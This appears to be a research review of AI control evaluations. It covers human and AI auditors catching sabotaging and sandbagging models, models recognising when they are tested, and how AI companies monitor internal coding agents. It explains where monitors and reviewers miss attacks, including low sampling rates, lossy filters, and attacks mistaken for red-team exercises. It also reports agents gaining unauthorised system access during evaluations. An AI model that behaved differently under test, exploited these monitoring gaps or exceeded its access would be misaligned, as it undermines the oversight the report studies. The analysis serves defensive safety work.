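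Auditors did much better against models that did not try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a shortened version of the audit Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work openly and mixed them with two benign ones. A researcher who has a similar role in the company's real audits had two hours to sort the five. He classified them all correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

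The automated part of the audit exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It produced about 2,100 transcripts, and the summaries of individual transcripts almost always mentioned the sabotage, but this evidence did not show up in the overall report or the average scores. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading transcripts with high scores for worrying behaviour. He knew he was looking for saboteurs, so he had good reason to keep reading after an unremarkable report. Someone who expected the model to be safe might have stopped at the report, but the experiment did not include such a person.

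The benign models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the task harder than a real audit in one respect. Treutlein and colleagues believe the automated scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if auditors had had a normal released model for comparison. With only five models, random guessing would get every answer right about 3% of the time, so the perfect score provides little information about the exact detection rate.

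Researchers have also built tests around sabotaged research code. One is *Auditing Sabotage Bench*, by Gan and colleagues (2026). Shenoy and colleagues point out that when the code in such tests comes from published work, an AI auditor may remember the correct result from its training. It could then spot a false conclusion that it would have missed in new research. Their own study avoided this by using new research questions.

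### What each group of auditors knew

| Experiment | What the auditors knew | Share of cases with a target | Harmless cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged research, human auditors | Each record had a 50% chance of sabotage | 53% of audits | Yes | 55% detected, 35% false alarms |
| Silent code defects, round one | Passing the checks did not guarantee correct code | 33%, plus 33% with obvious errors | Yes, but no false-alarm rate | 28% resolved |
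| Silent code defects, round two | The same, plus their results from round one | 33%, plus 33% with obvious errors | Yes, but no false-alarm rate | 51% resolved |
| Hidden objective | Something was wrong with the model | 100% | No | 3 of 4 teams found it |
| Sandbagging, first phase | Some models might be sandbagging | 40% | Yes | 1 of 2 caught, 3 of 3 harmless models accused |
| Sandbagging, second phase | The same | 40% | Yes | 1 of 2 caught, 2 of 3 harmless models accused |
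| Overt saboteurs | Each model was either a saboteur or benign | 60% | Yes | 3 of 3 caught, no benign model accused |

The table shows no consistent relationship between what auditors knew and how well they did. The sandbagging team knew it was looking for deceptive models but did badly because the red team had worked hard to mislead it. The auditor who faced the overt saboteurs had similar knowledge and did very well. The cases varied so much in difficulty that comparing the experiments can't show how the auditors' knowledge affected their performance.

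Measuring how much it helps auditors to know an attack is present would take an experiment in which one group knows about the test and another believes the same cases are ordinary work. None of these studies did this, and there seems to be no published study of AI auditing that has. Such an experiment would face fewer practical obstacles than in medicine, since researchers can give exact copies of the same agent records to as many people as they like. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly the right structure. Eight researchers looked for errors in the same AI-written paper and codebase, and only some of them had an AI auditing tool. A similar experiment could vary what the auditors are told instead of whether they have the tool.

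The nearest substitute uses an AI model as the reviewer. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check 40 short financial briefs that another model had drafted, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. Claude reviewed the same drafts under different instructions, which gave the error rate either correctly as 30% or falsely as 3%. It caught all 12 wrong figures when given the correct rate but only three when given the false one, which left a wrong figure in 22.5% of the finished briefs.

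The whole difference arose because the reviewer checked less. It could look up lines in the companies' accounts, but with the false rate it looked up nothing for 29 of the 40 drafts. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. A warning that claims about the drafter's record were unverified helped little, and the reviewer then caught five of the 12.

This was sensible behaviour given what the reviewer had been told. Under the instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours, so checking every line was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. At the stated rate of 3%, the best policy was to let nearly everything through. A company that gives an AI monitor a realistic attack rate and realistic penalties for checks and misses could get the same result unless the penalty for a missed attack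 is large enough.

Lijo's experiment kept the drafts identical and changed only what the reviewer believed, so it is the clearest evidence here that expecting targets to be rare can lower detection. However, it tested one model on ordinary errors with explicit prices, which a person reviewing code doesn't have. The reviewer also knew in both conditions that its job was to look for errors, so the test was always declared in a loose sense.

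### The case that these tests understate performance

Auditors may have done poorly in these studies partly because they had too little time. In the sabotage study, they had 90 minutes to understand projects that could have taken a researcher up to two weeks. Their AUROC rose from 0.51 after 30 minutes to 0.56 after an hour and 0.59 at the end, so more time might have helped, though an increase this small could be due to chance. The team auditing for sandbagging was also short of time. Taylor and colleagues found afterwards that further training runs would probably have exposed the second sandbagger and cleared another harmless model.

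The auditors were also unfamiliar with the projects, whereas a colleague who has worked on a codebase for a year may see at once that a choice is odd. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that auditors with more experience of AI safety research might do significantly better, but they found no clear relationship between experience and performance among the 15 auditors who described their experience. Dissanayake and colleagues did find that performance rose with skill in Python, with beginners resolving 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%.

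The saboteur knew far more than most attackers would. He had first done each project honestly, so he knew the true answer and could choose which false one to aim for. He also had unlimited time to think. To test how much knowing the true answer helped, Shenoy and colleagues asked researchers to predict the results of six experiments in advance. On average, only 40% of the predictions were fully correct. The saboteur also changed his early plans substantially after seeing the honest results. An agent working on a new question would not have those results, and might leave more evidence.

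Finally, the study scored each auditor alone, but a company could assign several people to an important project and combine their findings. When the researchers gave each flaw its best grade from any of three 30-minute reports by different people, the score for major flaws was 39%, compared with 25% for one person's 90-minute report. They used the answer key to pick out the right guesses, so a real team would gain less.

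Combining judgments can also fail when targets are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled data for AI systems showed the usual prevalence effect, missing more targets when targets were rare. Larger groups usually had fewer misses and fewer false alarms. But in one condition with 10% prevalence, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and adding more judgments raised the group's miss rate. If most auditors would pass a sabotaged record, a majority vote is more likely to pass it than a single auditor is.

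The sabotage study also made auditing easier than it would be in practice by requiring the saboteur to attack every project he was given, even when he had no good way to do it. A real saboteur could work honestly until a promising opportunity came along. No human or AI auditor identified any flaw in the two attacks he had expected to be hardest to catch. The human auditors' suspicions were still informative, with an AUROC of 0.75 for those two attacks, but two attacks are too few to show whether general suspicion would protect a company from a selective attacker.

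The 90-minute limit also does not make the test harsher than ordinary review. Shenoy and colleagues describe their procedure as intensive review of a selected project, so the time is short only compared with a serious investigation.

The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. Unfamiliar projects, limited time and a well-informed saboteur all reduce how much auditors could catch, and a company might do better if it removed some of these handicaps. But the handicaps would reduce performance equally if the same people audited the same records without knowing about the test, so they are no reason to think that a declared test understates what those people would catch in a blind one.

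The evidence suggests that control evaluations overstate the detection rate. The sabotage auditors' 55% detection rate depended heavily on a stated prevalence of sabotage that no company expects to see, and Lijo's reviewer caught a quarter as many errors when it expected them to be rare. The improvement between rounds in the programming study is also consistent with overstatement, though practice may explain some of it.

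The argument that the evaluation understates performance is stronger for discriminability, the auditors' ability to tell attacks from honest work. An AUROC of 0.59 is close to chance, so knowing about the test cannot have raised it much, whereas more time, familiar code or a less well-informed attacker could raise it substantially. A company that improved its auditing in these ways might reach a much higher AUROC and still catch few attacks in routine work if its auditors began each case almost certain that the agent was honest.

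## Whether AI models recognise tests

Human auditors usually learn about a test from its organisers, but an AI model may infer from the material alone that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) recount an early case in *EvalDetectBench*. In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus speculated during a retrieval task that someone had inserted a passage "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Control evaluations use AI models both as agents and as monitors, and evaluation awareness in either role can distort the results.

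### How researchers measure it

The simplest way to check whether a model recognises tests is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from deployment, meaning ordinary use. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on how well the model recognises tests unprompted, because a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to notice it on its own. But the question may itself make the model suspicious, and nobody has tested whether models answer it honestly.

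Researchers can also search a model's reasoning for remarks such as "this appears to be a test", usually with the help of another AI model. These remarks, known as stated or verbalised awareness, show that the model considered the possibility unprompted, but this method misses anything the model doesn't write down. How often the remarks appear depends heavily on the test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports a rate of 1% to 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whereas an earlier study by Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, found them in up to a third of that model's runs in tests for scheming.

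With access to a model's weights, researchers can train a classifier on its internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this for six open-weight models. They used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in internal activity between the two kinds of prompt and used the result as a scale for scoring new prompts. At the most informative stage of processing, the scale separated real conversations from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model.

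Such a classifier may detect the layout of benchmark questions rather than their purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that classifiers responded overwhelmingly to the structured formats typical of benchmarks and failed on free-form prompts. Asking models whether they are being tested has the same weakness. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models on 5,733 prompts in which test and non-test prompts could each appear in either format. The best model reached an AUROC of only 0.62, and two models that had scored 0.68 and 0.64 on ordinary transcripts fell to about 0.5, which is chance level. A model that relies on format could still behave differently in tests, as long as the tests keep their usual format.

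### EvalDetectBench

Li and colleagues released EvalDetectBench in September 2026. It contains 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment. About a third of the transcripts show agents at work. The deployment transcripts come from public sources, such as coding sessions that developers published and chats that users shared.

The researchers wrote or adapted 20 questions. Some were blunt and others were indirect, such as whether an interaction seems to have arisen naturally. For each model, they used a fifth of the transcripts to find the set of up to five questions that worked best. A transcript's score was the share of those questions to which the model answered "evaluation".

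All 12 models recognised tests much better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, and the four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which are probably better at recognising tests.

The study also found that using the same questions for every model can underestimate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08. Results can also be misleading depending on which model wrote the deployment transcripts. When six models each judged real coding conversations continued by all six, every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's the most natural. On a scale where 1 means "certainly a test", Claude's transcripts averaged 0.41, GPT's 0.53 and Gemini's 0.60. A study that took its deployment transcripts from Claude and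 its tests from Gemini would therefore make models look better at recognising tests than they are.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and can mention it without behaving differently. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues that researchers should treat recognising a test, mentioning it and behaving differently as separate things. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used simulated work inside an AI company to measure whether three Claude models recognised tests and whether they mentioned them. Anthropic published the results in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which describes the model's safety tests at release.

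| Model | Mentioned being evaluated | Recognised a single test when asked | Picked the test from a pair when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 15% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 45.5% | 80% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests least often but recognised them best, so anyone reading only its reasoning would have concluded that awareness had fallen. The paired comparisons are the most informative of the three measures. Each pair contained one test and one real conversation, so guessing would be right half the time, and under detection theory the share of correct choices equals the AUROC. The single-test figures can't be read the same way unless we know how often each model mistook real work for a test.

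Heidari and colleagues found a similar mismatch within individual models. They gave each of six models 1,000 questions from a test of honesty, three times each, and had another model check the answers for stated awareness of being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained none. The strength of a model's internal signal that a question was a test did not reliably predict stated awareness, and the correlation between the two never exceeded 0.19. But when the researchers strengthened this signal in several of the models, stated awareness rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

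Other researchers have trained models to act on awareness of being tested in a harmless way that can be measured directly. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) more often in tests. They then regenerated the reasoning until no remark about a test remained. The main model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller model used them 65 points more often. In *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness*, models with similar training normally stated nearly all of their awareness, but left much of it unstated when told to answer immediately. These experiments show that a model can act on awareness it doesn't state, but they don't measure how often ordinary models do.

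Nayan and colleagues tested whether open-weight models that scored high on one of several measures also scored high on the others. Only one of 15 correlations was statistically significant, and it was strongly negative (−0.79): models that were better at recognising tests tended to have safety behaviour that was less resistant to changes in how a request was framed. They conclude that no single awareness score is a reliable guide to a model's safety in deployment.

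### The disagreement over consequences

Some of the evidence that awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour comes from experiments that alter this awareness. Hobbhahn reports that removing it made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it made that behaviour rarer. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, found that models may also comply more readily with harmful requests when they see no real consequences, so awareness doesn't always make a model look safer. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* summarises a study by the AI company Goodfire and UK AISI, which found that newer open-weight models more often state awareness of being tested and that this inflates their measured safety.

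Concern about such effects has already stopped one safety assessment. Apollo Research received two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. In preliminary tests it saw no egregious misalignment but a high level of stated awareness of being tested, and it concluded that it could learn little without substantial further experiments. According to a summary Anthropic published with Apollo's agreement, Apollo gave no formal assessment, and its tests should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Apollo judged that its tests couldn't rule out an effect of awareness on the model's behaviour, but it did not show that there was one.

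However, Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan's own results are consistent with this. He trained two small open-weight models on harmful advice and measured how their answers to safety questions changed. Answers to the most test-like questions changed at least as much as the others, although he could not rule out an effect of test awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which only five showed a gap in compliance of more than 1% between the conditions compared.

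Both sides may be right, because a model's remark about being tested can predict its behaviour without causing it. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) divides such remarks into those about testing the model's abilities and those about testing its limits. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher after remarks about abilities than after remarks about limits. But a request that prompts a remark about limits is probably one the model would have refused anyway.

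To isolate the effect of the remark, *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* compares reasoning that kept it with reasoning that restarted just before it. In cases with no later mention of a test, keeping a remark about limits raised refusals by only 3.9 points. Keeping a remark about abilities raised them by 0.8 points, which could be chance. The two groups may have differed in other ways, because in one the model had thought of a test and moved on, while in the other it had never mentioned one. Even so, the small difference fits Knecht's finding. It also doesn't contradict the experiments that alter awareness inside the model, since those may also change awareness that never appears in the reasoning.

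The effect can also depend on the test's apparent purpose. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered compliance to 13.2%, but telling them that the situation was real also lowered it, to 12.2%. Both introductions may simply have signalled that the answer mattered. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model, Qwen2-7B.

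Most of these experiments measured whether a model refuses a harmful request in a chat. An agent deciding whether to sabotage a long project would have a stronger reason to avoid getting caught, so a small effect on refusals is weak evidence of a small effect on sabotage.

### Recent system cards

OpenAI reports on a broader category it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. This can occur in training as well as in tests. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and six days later added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and should be considered alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

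The critical article *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* reports that GPT-6 Astra reasoned about grading in at least half of its runs on one contrived test. It suggests that the model may also have recognised the test in other runs without saying so. OpenAI's measure can't confirm or rule this out, because it relies on a model reading Astra's written reasoning.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If this ability to evade monitors affects what a model writes about tests, its statements will become a less reliable measure of whether it recognises them, just as it gets better at doing so.

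### Two distortions

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in deployment, which makes attacks look rarer than they are. If an AI monitor recognises a test, it may flag more records, which makes attacks look easier to catch. The expected number of undetected attacks depends on the attack rate multiplied by the share the monitor misses, so the two errors compound.

Suppose an agent would sabotage 2 tasks in 10,000 in deployment but only 1 in 10,000 in tests, and its monitor catches 60% of attacks in deployment but 80% in tests. A company relying on the tests would expect 0.2 undetected attacks per 10,000 tasks, but the true figure would be 0.8, four times as many.

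Control evaluations mostly avoid the first error because they instruct their agents to attack, but awareness of the test could still affect the quality of the attacks. An agent that treats the exercise as a game might try less hard than a real saboteur, which would raise the detection rate. It might also take risks that it would avoid if the consequences were real.

The second error remains even when the evaluators have instructed the agent to attack. EvalDetectBench is more directly relevant to monitors than to agents, since its models read finished transcripts, much as a monitor does. It shows that a monitor could often recognise a test, but not that doing so would make it more suspicious. A monitor might even give a staged attack a lower suspicion score because it could see that nobody would be harmed.

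Test recognition causes a different problem if evaluators take harmless records from real work and attacks from a constructed environment, because the monitor could then separate the two by how artificial the records look. A monitor that recognised tests as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did in EvalDetectBench, and flagged anything that looked like a test, would reach an AUROC of about 0.89 even if it could not otherwise detect attacks. METR's evaluation avoided this by using the same tasks for runs with and without a secret side task.

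### Experiments that change what an AI monitor believes

No published control evaluation seems to vary the attack rate stated to an AI monitor, or the share of attacks among the records it sees together. The closest evidence comes from experiments by Lijo and Laubrock on other kinds of review, in which a stated rate changed how much an AI reviewer checked or where it set its criterion. An AI monitor would probably also respond to a stated attack rate, but these results can't show by how much.

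Anthropic has tested a different kind of prior, the monitor's belief about who did the work. It asked Claude models to score records of agents' work for safety from 0 to 10. Some of the records contained unacceptable actions, such as misleading the user. Anthropic told the graders either that Claude had produced the record or that another company's model had, but the records came from a model that was not among the graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave measurably more lenient scores to work they believed was Claude's, especially after a reminder that they were Claude themselves. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points.

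That experiment is a useful model for studying test awareness. Evaluators could give a monitor identical records and say that they came from a test, say that they came from routine work, or not mention a source. Any difference in the scores would then be due to the label. Evaluators would need both sabotaged and honest records to tell whether the label changed how readily the monitor flags records or how well it distinguishes the two kinds.

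*Monitoring Untrusted Cyber-Offense Agents* (2026) reports that rescoring the same 300 transcripts with the same monitor traced part of its near-chance AUROC to the wording of the request for a score. A comparison of declared and blind tests would therefore have to use the same wording in both.

The test environment can also shift scores. Olmo and colleagues used test records to predict the average suspicion that attacks would arouse in deployment-like settings. The typical error was 0.26 points on a ten-point scale when the records came from simulations built to match those settings, and 2.82 points when they came from an existing benchmark, BashArena. An error that large could easily put a typical attack on the wrong side of a threshold. But the environments also differed in their tasks, so the gap doesn't show that monitors recognised the benchmark as a test.

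### Tests built from real usage

Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real work. Anthropic took 9,000 random requests that its staff had made to Claude Code, its coding agent, reran them with Claude Opus 4.6, and found no sabotage. The true rate on such requests could still be as high as about 1 in 3,000 if the review would have caught every case, or about 1 in 1,500 if it would have caught only half. OpenAI similarly simulated deployment based on internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, to forecast misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra.

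Williams, Raymond and Carroll at OpenAI proposed another method in 2025, which keeps a real conversation but replaces the last response with one from the model under test. The earlier responses may still be in another model's style. Li and colleagues checked whether replacing more of the conversation would remove this style. They regenerated up to nine messages, but the original model's identity still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed, and this share did not fall steadily as they replaced more messages. They recommend using conversations from the same model family where possible.

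Models can mistake real material for a test. In EvalDetectBench's comparison of six models, deployment transcripts averaged between 0.41 and 0.60 on a scale of how test-like they seemed, depending on which model family had written them. Evaluators therefore need to compare a test with real work, not just count how often a model calls it a test. In a paired comparison like UK AISI's, a perfectly realistic test would reduce the model's score to 50%, the level expected from guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80% against UK AISI's simulations, so they still differed noticeably from real use.

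Adding realistic detail may not be the best way to close the gap. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that open-weight models' awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario around it was. Removing instructions that encouraged the models to reflect on their thinking also eliminated this awareness, even in capable models. A company could remove such instructions from its tests only if its deployed agents also worked without them, because otherwise the tests would no longer match deployment.

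Basing tests on real usage is also a more complete remedy for agents than for monitors. Testing an agent requires only a realistic task, but testing a monitor requires records of attacks, and ordinary work supplies few or no known examples. Evaluators therefore have to construct them, and the constructed records could be easier to spot among real harmless ones.

Making tests rare would help against a monitor that takes rarity into account. Suppose that one record in 1,000 is a test and that the monitor distinguishes tests from real records with an AUROC of 0.89. If its scores for the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that mislabelled 5% of real records as tests would correctly label about 54% of actual tests. Only about one in 94 of the records labelled as tests would be a test, so there would be little reason for the monitor to treat them differently. But a monitor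 that ignored rarity and read every record it labelled as a test more carefully would give that extra care to about half of the test attacks and only 5% of real attacks, if the real attacks looked like ordinary work.

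## What AI companies report about reviewing their agents' work

The experiments described so far do not show how well review works inside the companies that build AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic use AI monitors to screen agents' records for human reviewers after the agents have acted, a practice known as offline monitoring. GovAI, a research organisation, examined this practice in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026) and knew of no other company that had published information about its offline monitoring.

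### OpenAI's first five months

OpenAI described its monitoring of internal coding agents in March 2026. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review each full session, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of its end. It rated anything suspicious for severity and alerted staff. It covered more than 99.9% of the traffic.

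Over five months, OpenAI's monitor read tens of millions of records. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, or roughly 45 a week, and many of these came from staff testing the system. No record from real use reached the highest alert level, which is meant for serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming.

Finding no attacks in 20 million records limits how common attacks can be only if the monitor would have caught them. If it caught every attack, the true rate would be below about 1 in 7 million, but if it couldn't detect some kind of attack, there would be no limit on how common that kind could be. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly in a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real deployment in several ways.

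OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every session that employees separately reported. According to GovAI's analysis, this is weak evidence because employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose 100 sessions contained serious misbehaviour and 20 of them were obvious. If employees reported ten of the obvious ones, and the monitor caught all 20 but none of the rest, it would have flagged every reported session while detecting only 20% of the misbehaving ones. The monitor did find incidents that nobody had reported, which makes it more useful but also confirms that employees' reports are an incomplete list to check it against.

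### Anthropic's monitors and their coverage

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes a similar review chain. For more than 90% of employees, an AI monitor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that their coding agents produced. Each check covered the session up to that point, so the monitor read more than a tenth of all actions. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common kinds of false alarm, and a summarising tool condensed the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

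Anthropic tested the monitor on synthetic attacks, which are constructed records of an agent doing harm. It flagged 91% of 187 subtle attacks, 98% of 46 attacks from outside researchers and all 37 of a simpler set. It also flagged all five real records that staff had edited to contain an attack. Those five are probably the most realistic, but flagging all five is compatible with a true detection rate of about 55%. Another model invented the agent's tool outputs in the set of 187, which may have made those records look artificial. The report gives no false-alarm rate for these tests.

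Coverage was wider by the summer, but uneven. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one monitor read all outputs of the most common agent tools, and another read fuller records for a quarter of the potentially consequential actions in common coding tools. For most other traffic that showed signs of tool use, the sampling rate was 0.2%. A monitor that catches 91% of the attacks it reads would catch fewer than 2 in 1,000 of the attacks in that traffic.

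*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's more recent volume at roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. The share of flags that a person reads in full has therefore fallen since February from about one in 500 to one in 2,000. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of agents' activity at either company.

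Anthropic discovered several real incidents in other ways. In one, an agent working outside the monitored systems deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff noticed because of the damage. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but has no monitoring record to check. In July, after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted a search, Anthropic found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. It found a fourth in August, seven months after it happened, while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four again.

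The searches in these cases included transcripts that nobody had examined before, so the cases do not prove that people find more once they know there is something to find. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, automatically and after the fact. The incidents are therefore better evidence of gaps in coverage than of inattentive reviewers. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

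### Testing stops before the human reviewer

An attack leads to a response only if every stage of the review chain passes it on, so the monitor's detection rate is an upper limit on the detection rate of the whole chain. There is less public evidence about the later stages.

| Stage | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| The monitor reads the record | OpenAI: over 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Anthropic: varies from full coverage to a fraction of 1% |
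| The monitor flags an attack | Anthropic: 91% of 187 synthetic attacks. OpenAI: a perfect score on an easier test |
| Filters keep the flag | Anthropic: large losses in some tests |
| A person recognises the attack and escalates it | No published figure |
| An investigation establishes what happened | Anthropic has not evaluated this |

Anthropic had not tested its filter in February. In the August figures, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the later stages cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases they also discarded most of the correct flags. With losses that large, a 91% detection rate at the first stage could fall below 46% before anyone reviewed the flags.

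GovAI's analysis recommends that companies publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It also asks for the proportion of traffic monitored, the delay before detection, and synthetic attacks that resemble the real attacks a company fears. The August results partly show how many synthetic attacks reach human review, but no company appears to have published the share that reviewers escalate or described an unannounced test of its human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues reached the same conclusion in November 2026 and noted that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Outside evaluators have stress-tested AI monitors at both companies, but in declared exercises, which provide little evidence of how human reviewers treat an attack they don't expect.

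OpenAI may have come close to such a test unintentionally. Its staff staged attacks that went to the same safety and security teams as real alerts. If those teams didn't know which cases were exercises, their decisions would show how often they escalated attacks under nearly blind conditions. IT Brief UK doesn't report how many exercises there were or what the reviewers knew about them.

The one admission that human reviewers have wrongly dismissed flags comes from Anthropic and concerns the environments in which it trains its models. Some of these environments reward cheating or contain tasks that can't be solved honestly. Anthropic found that reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer than they should have been. The company doesn't say how often this happened. The rarity of flawed environments is unlikely to explain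 the mistakes, since Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments for problems during a month-long freeze. Workload is a more plausible explanation, because flawed environments were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them.

### How rare an attack is in the queue

In the earlier example of a review queue, about one flagged record in 63 was a real attack, but attacks may be far rarer than in that example. Suppose one record in 100,000 is an attack, and the monitor flags 80% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless records. Ten million records would contain 100 attacks. The monitor would flag 80 of them and about 10,000 harmless records, so about one flagged record in 126 would be a real attack.

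At that prevalence, a reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 who considered a miss no worse than a false alarm would catch about 8% of attacks, compared with 84% in a test where half the items were attacks.

Reading capacity matters even more in this example. If people had time to read only 50 of the 10,080 flagged cases and picked them at random, they would find 0.4 attacks on average. A filter that removed false alarms as effectively as Anthropic's but lost half of the correct flags would leave 40 attacks and about 54 harmless cases. A random 50 of those would include about 21 attacks, roughly 50 times as many as without the filter, even though the filter had discarded 40 real attacks.

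It also raises the prevalence among the remaining cases to 43%, close to the even odds in the study by Shenoy and colleagues. A declared test with frequent attacks might therefore imitate the last stage of review fairly well, provided the reviewers believed attacks were that common.

They probably wouldn't. If one record in 100,000 were an attack, 20 million of OpenAI's records would have contained 200 attacks, and a monitor that caught 80% of them would have flagged 160. None of the real records reached the highest severity level, so either attacks are much rarer than in this example or the monitor misses or underrates nearly all of them. At one attack in 10 million records, only about one case in 136 would be a real attack, even after the filter. Reviewers who have worked through such a queue for months without confirming an attack have good reason to expect the next case to be harmless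 too.

### When most alarming cases are exercises

Tests add attacks to the review queue, which may keep reviewers alert, as probe trials did in Becker's visual search experiments. But at a company that often tests its monitors, a reviewer who finds strange code has another innocent explanation besides a mistake, because a colleague could have planted it as a test.

Suppose the company in the example adds 1,000 synthetic attacks to its ten million records, and the monitor catches 80% of them, the same rate as for real attacks. The review queue then contains 800 synthetic attacks and 80 real ones. A reviewer who recognises an attack but can't tell who was behind it should think it about 91% likely to be synthetic. If the reviewer labels it "red team" and doesn't escalate it, the company's test results will show excellent detection while real attacks go uninvestigated. This mistake becomes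 more reasonable as the synthetic attacks become more realistic.

Staged cases can make up an even larger share of the alarming material. In 2026, Anthropic searched old conversations from contractors whose traffic had bypassed a safety filter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Only 62, or about one in 19, came from neither Anthropic's teams nor red-teaming, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse among them.

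Even a case known to come from a red team might be a real attack. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have obtained a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. There seems to be no published case of a reviewer at an AI company mistaking a real attack for a test. The risk of this mistake is much smaller where reviewers must escalate every case before anyone checks whether it was planted.

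### How developers check agents' work

Most of the people who look at an agent's work are the developers who asked for it, not safety reviewers. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 who used coding agents at least weekly. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked and instead checked the result afterwards. Most never set out to read its reasoning.

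Some developers checked the agent's work thoroughly. One, working on part of a larger system, read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on knowing exactly what the code did. But there was a lot of code, it was harder to follow than code the developers had written themselves, and each correction by the agent could mean reading everything again. Many therefore judged the work by the agent's plan, skimmed the changes and summaries, or took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. When the work was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding the code "looked legit".

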